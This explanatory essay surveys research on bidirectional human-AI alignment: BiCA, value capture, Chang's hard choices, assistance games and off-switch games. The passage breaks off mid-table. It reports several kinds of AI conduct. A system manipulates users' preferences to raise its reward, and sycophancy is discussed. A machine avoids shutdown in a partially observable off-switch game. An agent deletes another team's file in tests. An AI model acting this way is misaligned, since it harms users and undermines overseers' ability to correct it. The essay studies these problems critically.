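Much of the writing on bidirectional alignment is conceptual. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) turned the idea into a training method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA) and tested it mainly on a navigation task.

In the task, an AI has up to 80 steps to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Obstacles fill 20 to 30 percent of the squares, and the AI sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. Its partner, the "human", sees the whole map and sends short signals, such as a compass direction or a number from one to four. The AI can reply with requests and proposals. Reaching the goal adds 50 points to the score, while each step subtracts 1 point, each collision 5 and each signal 0.05. A run that reaches the goal in 20 steps with one collision and 40 signals therefore scores 50 − 20 − 5 − 2 = 23.

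Besides the two partners, the system has a generator that develops the AI's signals, a mapper that translates the human's internal representation of the situation into the AI's, and an instructor that sometimes advises the human. Training tries to make one quantity as small as possible:

L = L_task + λ_A [D(π_A ‖ π_A0) − τ_A]₊ + λ_H [D(π_H ‖ π_H0) − τ_H]₊ + β L_IB + μ L_rep + κ L_teach

The terms work as follows:

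- L_task falls as the partners earn more points. Both learn by a standard method of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward.
- The term with λ_A limits the AI's drift. D measures how far its current behavior π_A has moved from its starting behavior π_A0, and τ_A is an allowance. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so drift within the allowance costs nothing.
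- The term with λ_H limits the human's drift in the same way, with a separate allowance τ_H.
- L_IB penalizes complicated messages and so keeps the shared language simple.
- L_rep measures the mismatch between the two partners' internal representations.
- L_teach measures how often the instructor steps in, which pushes the pair to manage without it.

The experimenters choose the weights β, μ and κ. The two λ values adjust during training. Each λ rises while the drift of the partner it applies to exceeds the allowance, and falls otherwise.

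The drift measure D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. To compute it, one multiplies each option's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, then adds up the results. For example, if the human at first signals "north" or "east" with equal probability in a given situation, and training raises "north" to 60 percent, then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If training raises it to 80 percent, D is about 0.19. With an illustrative allowance of 0.1, the first change incurs no penalty, and the second incurs a penalty on the excess of 0.09.

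Pairs trained with BiCA reached the goal in 85.5 percent of runs, versus 70.3 percent for pairs in which only the AI adapted. They also took fewer steps on average, 53.8 compared with 59.7.

The "human" in this experiment was a second neural network, which had a 10 percent chance of updating its table of signals whenever it received a message or advice, and which garbled about 5 percent of its signals. Li and Song fixed the reward that both partners shared, so the two never disagreed about what to aim for, and neither had any values that the other could change. The experiment therefore concerns how two programs develop a common language for a given goal. This is relevant to the technical half of alignment, since partners who misread each other can fail even when they share a goal. It has no bearing on whether people and AI can arrive at a good goal together.

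The comparison is flawed even as a test of mutual adaptation. In the one-way version, Li and Song prevented the human from adapting but also removed the signal generator, the mapper and the instructor, any of which could account for the 15 points. A better comparison would have kept all three and changed only whether the human could adapt. Some of the paper's other figures follow almost directly from the study's design, such as a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6 percent against 27.2 percent for pairs with a human who could not adapt.

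The appendix also reports 15 variants of the method, each with some component or setting changed. They succeeded in only 3 to 16 percent of runs, compared with 85.5 percent for the main system. Li and Song describe the environment as the same one and don't explain why modest changes would lower the success rate so much. The main result is weak evidence until somebody reproduces it.

The limit on the human's drift is still an interesting idea because it treats how much AI changes a person as something to limit, but it would be hard to apply to real people. In the simulation, training can keep the human within the limit by adjusting the network directly. If the human were a doctor, a developer could only restrain the AI after her decisions had shifted too far, and would need a record of her earlier decisions to measure the shift.

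The measure also gives the size of a change in behavior but not its kind. Suppose the doctor used to ask half her patients about care at home. D is about 0.19 whether she now asks 80 percent of them or only 20 percent. The first change is probably good for patients and the second is probably bad, but both use the same amount of the allowance.

### What real users do about misalignment

Users bring their own values to the collaboration. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied 12 people from various disciplines who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, the participants kept a "misalignment diary" of what they had asked for, how the answer fell short, what they did about it and how it turned out. Then, in four workshops of about three hours each, they discussed which values had been at stake and designed imaginary tools for dealing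 with such cases. Arzberger and colleagues presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

Many of the diary entries concerned ordinary failures, such as invented sources or code fixes that the model presented as certain to work but that didn't. Values mostly came up through such failures. One participant asked in general terms for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to handle distress among research participants, and the model suggested that the study include people in the middle of a mental health crisis. These cases fit the argument that people recognize what matters more easily than they can list it.

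Arzberger and colleagues derived four user roles from the participants' ideas. A calibrator adjusts the model's output, a sensemaker tries to understand the model's point of view, a boundary setter decides when not to use the model, and a community steward helps develop shared norms for using it. The proposed tools included a world map showing where an answer's material comes from, with a compass for redirecting the model, and sliders for trade-offs between values. One participant wanted a daily limit on use. These ideas remained sketches, so the study is evidence of what some users would like but doesn't test whether the ideas would work.

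Several groups considered it legitimate to stop using the model, particularly when its behavior conflicted with care for vulnerable people. People who stop are also adapting, because they change their habits to keep their values. A developer who measures success by usage would count their leaving as a failure.

Not everyone wanted to take on such roles. One participant knew no tricks for writing better prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". Arzberger and colleagues warn that their approach could shift the work of alignment onto users who lack the time or desire for it. They want participation to be optional and developers to remain responsible for harms. They recruited their participants from academic networks, and people with less flexible jobs may have even less patience for this work.

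Those who do want to correct a model need a better way to tell it what is wrong. Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, propose that the person and the AI both state the parts of their reasoning, such as purpose, evidence, assumptions and consequences. They divide joint data analysis into four pairs of roles, and the two directions of alignment differ from pair to pair:

| Human and AI roles | What the AI adapts to | What the person learns |
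|---|---|---|
| Explorer and guide | Whether the user is looking for trends or oddities | What the AI tends to suggest, and its biases |
| Investigator and informant | The user's standards of evidence | When the data or the model limit a conclusion |
| Teacher and student | The user's corrections and explanations | How this feedback has changed the AI |
| Judge and advocate | The priorities among values | What the AI can and can't do |

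A person can also teach the AI in one session and learn from it in the next. In any role, the user could reject a particular assumption or point out a missing consequence instead of giving the whole answer a thumbs down. For example, the doctor could mark the assumption that somebody will be at home. Dasgupta and colleagues have not tested the framework with users. It also depends on the AI's stated reasons being the ones that produced its answer, which is a lot to assume about current models.

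They presented the framework in April 2026 at a CHI conference workshop on bidirectional alignment. The workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), still listed basic questions as open, including which values should guide mutual adaptation and how to measure its success.

### When agreement stops being evidence

The main objection to bidirectional alignment is that if the AI changes what people want, how often they agree with it no longer shows whether it serves them.

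Suppose the doctor agrees with her discharge assistant on 70 percent of patients in January and 95 percent in December. The assistant may have learned from her corrections, or she may have learned from it which blood values predict a relapse. But she may instead have stopped asking about patients' homes because the assistant never mentions them, and she may now believe that a discharge is good if the patient isn't readmitted. The agreement rate is 95 percent in each case, but patients are worse off in the last one.

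*The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, calls this the reverse alignment problem. People can bring machines and human values together by making machines sensitive to the full complexity of those values, which is notoriously difficult, or by simplifying the values until machines can satisfy them. The article argues that this simplification has already begun through value capture, an idea from the philosopher C. T. Nguyen. In value capture, people replace a rich value with a simple proxy that a system can measure and maximize, and later they come to care about the proxy itself, often without noticing. The readmission rate is a good candidate for such a proxy, since it is much easier to count than whether a patient is doing well at home.

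Value capture can happen without AI, and a hospital could cause it with a monthly spreadsheet. AI that adapts to its users can add an incentive to change them, and Carroll and colleagues show how this incentive arises even when the developers only want to satisfy the user.

They replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want an AI system to show him any, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would always want to see them. The first showing converts Bob, but he rates it at −100. He rates each later showing at +100, so the total after three is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore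 convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Bob is sincerely satisfied at the end, so asking him then whether the system serves him well doesn't reveal the problem. No single policy is best by both of his reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Holding the AI to the person's original preferences can also cause problems. The assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a person's unknown goal, usually assumes that this goal stays the same. But if Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system, an AI that follows his original preferences will try to keep him one, and even to win him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Refusing may be right if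 she is just tempted that evening, but wrong if she has thought about it and changed her mind.

The numbers alone are also not enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that looks desirable. For instance, a student might hate her first piano lesson but come to love playing because of it. Most people would want a teacher to be able to influence a student in this way.

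The objection is strongest against the idea that mutual adaptation can itself supply the joint system's goals. If whatever the two partners converge on counts as aligned, converting Bob counts as a success. The objection is weaker against the milder program of Shen and colleagues, in which people learn how AI works and become better at criticizing it. The doctor who discovers that her assistant ignores patients' home circumstances still has her own standard for a good discharge. But that program depends on people keeping such standards while they adapt, and experiments have found that AI can shift people's judgments.

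### Limits on influence, and who sets them

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user can change. They differ in which of the person's preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
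| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the AI little it may do |
| Myopic | Current ones, for the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
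| Privileged | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The final-preferences objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because a model can earn a good rating by winning over the person who gives it.

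The objective in the last row is their own proposal. An AI policy is unambiguously desirable if it is expected to do at least as well as no AI action, judged by every reward function the person could come to have. The designer picks one of these policies such that no other among them does better by some of these reward functions without doing worse by others. This rule forbids converting Bob, because Bob objects to it before he is converted. It could allow the discharge assistant to remind the doctor to ask about care at home, if she would approve of the reminder both now and after a year with the software.

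This rule is the most promising of the eight for bidirectional alignment, because it permits an AI to change people when all their possible selves would welcome the result. However, any one of those selves can veto a change. A health assistant might have to avoid giving a user advice about smoking if she would resent it in one possible state of mind, even if she would be grateful in all the others. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction would satisfy the rule. The rule also needs a definition of inaction, which becomes harder to give once a hospital has used the software for years and nobody knows how its doctors would think without it.

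Li and Song themselves chose how far the human could drift, and they write that the proper limits on AI's influence over human thinking need broader consideration. Among their 15 variants, looser limits on drift had a success rate of 15.6 percent, against 6.3 percent for tight ones. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/32, so this difference could amount to three runs. If the difference is real, anyone paid for performance has a reason to loosen the limits. Carroll and colleagues write that the economic incentives of AI developers often conflict with users' well-being.

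Users have a better claim to decide how AI may change them, and the daily limit from the Delft workshops would let them do so. But the change can affect what they decide. Bob would set one limit before his conversion and a different one afterwards. Holding him to the first limit protects him from manipulation, but like Alice's promise, it may also stop him from acting on a reasonable change of mind.

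The user's consent isn't enough when she makes decisions about other people, as the doctor does. Dasgupta and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which consequences and points of view the shared reasoning must include, not only to judge the results afterwards. Tzeng and Dignum think that how to reconcile different people's values is a normative question that optimization can't settle.

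A hospital could ask patients, and doctors who have never used the assistant, to review a sample of its discharges every year. The assistant would have had little chance to change these reviewers' standards, so they could notice that the ward's standards had changed. They might still disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

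## The view that people should decide where values conflict

In some choices, values conflict and no option is best. In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that a machine should recognize these hard choices and pass them to a person, who settles them by committing to an option, a task she thinks no machine can take over. People would then set a joint system's goals deliberately as they made each hard choice, whereas under mutual adaptation the goals emerge from months of small adjustments that perhaps nobody has judged to be good.

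Chang expects machines to go on making choices for people and asks which ones they should hand back. She does not want people to approve everything a machine does. Some technologists would allow AI only as an aid to human decisions, but she doubts that any government could enforce such a rule, and algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage.

### Parity and the small improvement test

Most theories of choice assume that if people can compare two options, one must be better than, worse than or as good as the other. Chang adds a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind but close in overall value, so neither is better, yet they are not equally good.

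Her main evidence is the small improvement test. In one example from her earlier paper *Hard Choices* (2017), a patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. All that matters is which hurts less by her own judgment, and she finds that neither does. To find out whether the two are equal for her, suppose a doctor offers to shorten the headache to 11 months:

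1. Neither the painful week nor the 12-month headache is better.
2. The 11-month headache is better than the 12-month headache.
3. The 11-month headache is still not better than the painful week.
4. If the painful week and the 12-month headache were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The 11-month headache would then be better than the painful week, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.

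A critic can say that the patient is merely unsure. Perhaps one option is less painful, and she can't tell which because she has never had a headache for a year. Chang's dessert example avoids this problem, because a diner can taste both the lemon sorbet and the apple pie and judge that neither tastes better, even with whipped cream added to the pie. Chang also argues that people can be confident enough to act on such judgments without being certain of them.

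The test rules out better, worse and equal, but the options might still be incomparable. Chang rejects this because people make hard choices rationally, which she thinks they couldn't do if there were no comparison to guide them. Each relation then calls for a different response:

| Relation | Difference in value | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better | Favors that option | Choose it |
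| Equally good | None | Pick either one |
| On a par | Real, but favors neither | Commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable | Cannot be stated | Choose arbitrarily, without guidance from reason |

A person commits to an option by standing behind some feature of it, which creates a new reason to choose it. Chang had to choose between law, which offered financial security and would have satisfied her family, and philosophy, which she loved. By her account, committing to philosophy made it the better career for her. Someone else could have committed to financial security and been just as rational. A person who drifts also chooses intentionally, but without standing behind any feature of the option, like a student who goes to law school because it is the easiest path.

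Chang holds that in a hard choice, the relation between the options never permits a coin toss. This is difficult to reconcile with her view that drifting is rational. In Off the Run's interview *how to think rationally*, she says that she drifts into haircuts and can treat them as if they were equally good. She would lose little if a machine picked her haircut at random. So parity alone does not justify interrupting a person, and the choice also has to matter to them.

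### Why a single score cannot represent parity

Suppose software rates the two treatments from 0 to 10 for mildness and for brevity, then takes the average. The painful week gets 2 for mildness and 8 for brevity, and the year of headaches gets 6 and 4. Both average 5, so the software reports a tie. Now suppose shortening the headaches to 11 months raises their brevity score to 4.5. Their average becomes 5.25 and the software recommends them, although the patient still finds neither option better.

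Different numbers would not help. If neither option is better, both must get the same score, and then any improvement to one gives it the higher score. Treating all scores within half a point of each other as on a par would not help either, because the 11-month and 12-month headaches would then also be on a par, although everyone prefers the shorter one.

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) concludes that parity sets a hard limit on AI decisions. Machine learning trains a system to raise or lower a single number, and in hard choices no single number represents what people value. Some researchers want machines to learn this number by observing a person's choices. Goodman objects that a person's values may not be fully formed until she chooses, so a machine could not learn them completely beforehand. He thinks more intelligence would not help, because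 resolving a hard choice takes commitment and only people can commit.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply for 40 jobs, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the employer fills every job with a qualified person. An employer who hires the same share of qualified men and qualified women takes 25 men and 15 women. An employer who hires the same share of all male and all female applicants takes 20 of each, which is 40 percent of the qualified men and 67 percent of the qualified women. The employer could satisfy both definitions of fairness only by giving some jobs to unqualified people. Goodman considers such definitions on a par and says people must commit to one before an AI system can apply it.

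The example shows that the definitions conflict, but not that they are on a par. One may be better for a particular kind of job. Many people who argue about fairness are also quite sure of their own definition, so they disagree but don't face a hard choice.

Goodman's limit is also narrower than it sounds. An AI can still select one of two options that are on a par, and neither selection would be a mistake. But if Chang is right, it can't commit on the person's behalf. In Cherwell's February 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, she explains why she cares about this by comparing an AI that selects for people to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life.

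### Two alleged mistakes in AI design

Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarizes a February 2025 talk in which Chang traced misalignment to two false assumptions about human values.

One assumption Chang rejects is that a non-evaluative proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. A hiring algorithm may look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees, and so reject good candidates from different backgrounds. The 30-day readmission rate is a similar proxy for a good hospital discharge. Chang thinks such proxies are bound to fail eventually. She wants developers to build "small AI" that works with values directly, with each system specialized in one kind of value problem.

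It is unclear how a machine could do this without proxies. If it learned from doctors' ratings of past discharges as good or bad, those ratings would be a proxy too, since doctors can be wrong about what was good for a patient. In the Off the Run interview, Chang suggests a more practical approach, in which machine learning would rank applicants only on narrow criteria such as test scores, not on broad goals like "best hire overall". The machine would still use proxies, but they would not decide the outcome.

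The other alleged mistake is assuming that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Developers usually give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. In Chang's example, Adam is a slow worker whom everyone likes, while Biff is very productive but a poor team player. A conventional system ranks one above the other or rates them equal. Chang wants it to report instead that they are on a par, so that the hiring committee has to ask which value it can stand behind. She also warns that a forced ranking can do lasting harm. If an algorithm wrongly records John as better than Mary, she may get a lower-paid job, and later systems may rate her lower because of that pay.

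Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's project to build such systems, which she leads with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes. AISI lists the project among those it has funded. The team is working on a rule-based recruitment tool that flags hard choices for a hiring committee. It is also building a prototype app that uses a language model to help people with hard choices in their own lives by explaining the values at stake and asking what they could commit to. The project was to last one year and use simplified "toy" models. Chang told Cherwell that she is working on only a very small part of the alignment problem, though she considers recognizing hard choices necessary for alignment.

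In the recruitment tool, the committee's decision also affects how the algorithm ranks later applicants. This saves work, but it can turn one committee's commitment into a rule for its successors. If the committee chooses Adam for his team spirit, the tool may rank the next applicant like him first without a human decision. Under Chang's own theory, people can withdraw a commitment at any time, so the tool would have to show later committees which rankings depend on an earlier commitment and let them reconsider it.

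### Whether a machine can recognize a hard choice

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) agrees that current AI mishandles hard choices but thinks Chang and Goodman haven't explained the problem well enough to solve it. In the version he presented at the FAccT conference in 2026, he separates two problems. The identification problem is that AI agents can't tell which choices are hard, and the resolution problem is that, even if they could, they couldn't resolve them as people do. He defines hard choices more broadly than Chang does, and he sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin for some of them, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

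Engineers can use Pareto optimization instead of a single score. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would keep both of the patient's treatments, since one is milder and the other is shorter. But Wang points out that it would also keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake if one of the objectives were enjoying cake. It can also keep options that are exactly equal overall, so the list of remaining options doesn't show which choices are hard.

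Language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that they predict what people would write and don't weigh real options. This reply is less convincing for models that act. An agent that deletes another team's file to free up space, as one did in Gray Swan's tests, has made a choice with real effects, however it reached that choice. It is more useful for a hospital to know whether an agent flags the right cases, which an experiment could test without settling whether the agent truly deliberates.

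Training an agent to do this from records of human behavior would be difficult. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it at random or committed to it after long thought, and the booking looks the same in each case. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, adds that a person who commits to tennis over soccer will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it, while a person who drifts may alternate between the two, as if she were indifferent.

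The usual way of collecting preferences makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people comparing answers for AI training generally have to prefer one and can't call the two incomparable. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions whether such comparisons are enough when a person's own values conflict. Developers could add an "incommensurable" button, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference.

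His own solution is an ensemble of scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. Each set of weights represents one permissible way to value the options. If all the models favor the same option, the agent chooses it, but if they disagree, the choice is hard.

In the treatment example, one model could put 60 percent of the weight on brevity and another only 40 percent, with the rest on mildness:

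| Option | 60 percent on brevity | 40 percent on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain for a week | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Headache for 12 months | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Headache for 11 months | 5.1 | 5.4 |

The models rank the painful week and the 12-month headache differently, and they still do when the headache is shortened to 11 months. Both rank the 11-month headache above the 12-month one, so the ensemble represents all the patient's judgments. If treatment shortened the headache to two months and raised its brevity score to 7, both models would rank it above the painful week and the choice would be easy. Goodman is therefore right that a single number can't represent parity, but a machine may be able to recognize parity using several numbers.

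Wang has not built or tested such an ensemble. A developer would have to set the range of permissible weights, and that range would determine how much is left for people to decide. For example, if the two models put 52 and 48 percent on brevity, both would prefer the 11-month headache to the painful week, and the patient would not be told there was a choice.

Another difficulty is that models could also disagree because the developers don't know the right weights. Wang insists that this differs from a hard choice, where no single set of weights is correct. But the doctor sees the same warning in both cases, and she needs to know which one she faces because asking the patient more questions may remove uncertainty, whereas if the options are on a par, she has to commit to one.

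### When there is no time to ask

Wang objects to Chang's remedy mainly because a person is often unavailable. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to divide risk between its passengers and other people on the road. Handing each choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. He sees similar problems in algorithmic trading, health care and war.

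If people don't decide, the machine has to pick at random or resolve the choice itself. Wang thinks that to resolve it, a machine would need to be able to revise its own objectives through deliberation, as people do when they rethink their priorities. He knows of no such technology and isn't sure that anyone should develop it, because a machine that can change its objectives may change them in ways that people don't want. People may also want to keep some decisions about values for themselves, even if machines become able to make them.

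People can sometimes settle a hard choice in advance, as one of Wang's own examples shows. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances makes access fairer between regions but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers identified the rules that no other rule beat on every measure and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, software can rank the candidates for each liver immediately.

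With this approach, people make the commitment when they write the rule, which suits frequent, similar decisions. It doesn't help with the patient whose daughter is away until Monday, because nobody wrote a rule for that situation. Chang's proposal works best for important, unusual decisions that leave someone time to think.

Wang also criticizes Chang and Goodman for not saying which kinds of AI they mean and for offering no constructive proposal. The Oxford project now provides one. He asks why AI must recognize hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary software that can't, and answers that AI handles a wider range of decisions with less supervision. That answer seems sufficient. Finally, he thinks Chang's theory doesn't apply to machines because it defines hard choices by a person's reasons, and machines don't respond to reasons. This objection matters less for her proposal,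 which only requires a machine to detect that a person faces a hard choice.

### A division of labor

Chang's proposal gives hybrid intelligence a principled way to divide decisions between machines and people. The machine decides only when one option is better on every reasonable weighing of the values involved, and it leaves the other decisions to people. If the woman recovering from pneumonia had a 60 percent chance of relapsing at home, the assistant could recommend that she stay without raising a question of values. If the chance were 8 percent, whether to accept the added risk for a night in her own bed may be a hard choice, and the assistant should present it as one.

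People can have this role without being better than machines at anything measurable. Many of the human strengths researchers listed in 2019 may disappear as AI improves. But on Chang's view, even a machine that could predict the woman's decision perfectly would not have committed for her. Anyone who thinks hard choices have a correct but hidden answer will find this less persuasive, because a machine might then find the answer before she does.

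An AI can still influence a choice it leaves to a person. Villiger thinks AI can help people commit by prompting them to reflect or by suggesting reasons, as long as they consider a reason and make it their own. But someone who faces a hard choice has no settled preference, so the way an assistant describes the options could easily influence her decision. Chang also wants broad criteria for what counts as a hard choice, which would return many decisions to people and could overload them.

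The proposal also leaves open who should make the choice. A patient who chooses between a week of pain and a year of headaches commits only herself, but when a hiring committee commits to team spirit, Biff loses the job and has no say.

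## A mathematical model of a machine that serves a person's unknown goal

Chang wants machines to hand back choices in which values conflict. A machine may also need to consult a person simply because it lacks information she has about what she wants. The assistance game models this situation mathematically. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which is also their name for the game. They begin with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, and conclude that designers should build machines that find the right purpose as they work, rather than put a specific purpose into them.

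The model's original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine watches someone's behavior and infers a goal that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which leaves out teaching, asking and explaining.

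### The rules of the game

The two players are a human, H, and a robot, R, which can be any machine or program. The game consists of:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to each player
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after the two actions
- Θ, the set of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's actual goal
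- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which depends on the goal and is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the probabilities of the various starting states and goals, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance selects a state and a goal. The human sees the goal and the robot doesn't. At every step both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H can use θ, while the robot's policy π_R can use only what has happened so far. The value of a pair of policies is the average total reward:

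V(π_H, π_R) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The formula expresses the idea of the joint system exactly, because it assigns a value to the person and the robot together and none to the robot alone. The same robot can serve a person well or badly depending on how she acts.

In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The robot follows the same policy both times, but the pair does better the second time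 because her action gives the robot more information about her preferences.

In one simulation, a person steered a robot across a map with several rewarding areas, for 500 randomly chosen goals. A demonstrator acting as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When the demonstrator acted as a teacher and visited the other good areas too, the robot afterwards performed significantly better. Because the person and the robot share a reward, both have a reason to communicate, and no programmer has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

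The best pair of policies is an ideal, because it assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the human sees the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow her policy. They suggest that calculating the best pair might still help people become better teachers, which is close to what supporters of bidirectional alignment want.

### When the machine should ask

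Suppose an AI assistant could book a nonrefundable train ticket that its user seems to want. The probability that she does want it is p. Booking it is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking her first subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome because it interrupts her.

Booking without asking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, or 30p − 20. If the assistant asks, it books the ticket only when she says yes, so asking is worth 10p − 1. The best choice depends on how likely the assistant thinks it is that she wants the ticket:

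| p | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Ask or book |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 | Book |

Asking prevents a loss of 20 whenever she doesn't want the ticket. At p = 0.95, the expected benefit is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the loss from interrupting her. At higher values of p, the assistant doesn't ask. It defers to her because her answer is useful, not because it was given a rule to respect her wishes, so it defers only while it is uncertain about them. It also doesn't ask when p is below 0.1, so a user with an unusual wish is neither asked nor given the ticket.

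*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes waiting as letting the human decide, so the model also applies to the train ticket. If the delay does no harm and the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting. With the ticket's numbers, waiting is worth 6 more than the next best option at p = 0.6, 0.2 more at p = 0.99, and nothing more once the robot is certain.

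People make mistakes, which weakens the robot's reason to wait. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 9p − 2(1 − p) − 1, and the assistant stops asking at about p = 0.89 instead of 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what she wants can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. This supports some disobedience, though they suggest that robots should err on the side of obeying.

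Making the machine permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that asks about every ticket wastes its user's time, and one that has no idea what she wants can't suggest a sensible ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, since too much confidence makes it hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective.

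Their result also assumes that the human knows whether the proposed action is good for her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine may have information that the human lacks, and under the best joint policy it sometimes avoids shutdown even though the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. If the doctor can't check a risk estimate, a machine that maximizes their shared reward may therefore give her corrections less weight.

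### From small grids to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the computation exponentially easier by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also works when the human isn't perfectly rational.

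In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a far larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each wrong one earns −1.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Working with a simulated builder, this assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with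 7 percent for the best assistant trained with the standard method. It also reduced the builder's block actions from 200 to 158.

To create the simulated builder, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained programs to imitate them. After 20 minutes, the best programs that relied only on imitation had finished 71 percent of a house, compared with 95 percent for real people, apparently because small errors accumulated. A program that combined imitation with planning reached 91 percent, and the researchers used it to train the assistant for the human study.

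In that study, 16 participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with three different helpers. They rated each helper from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
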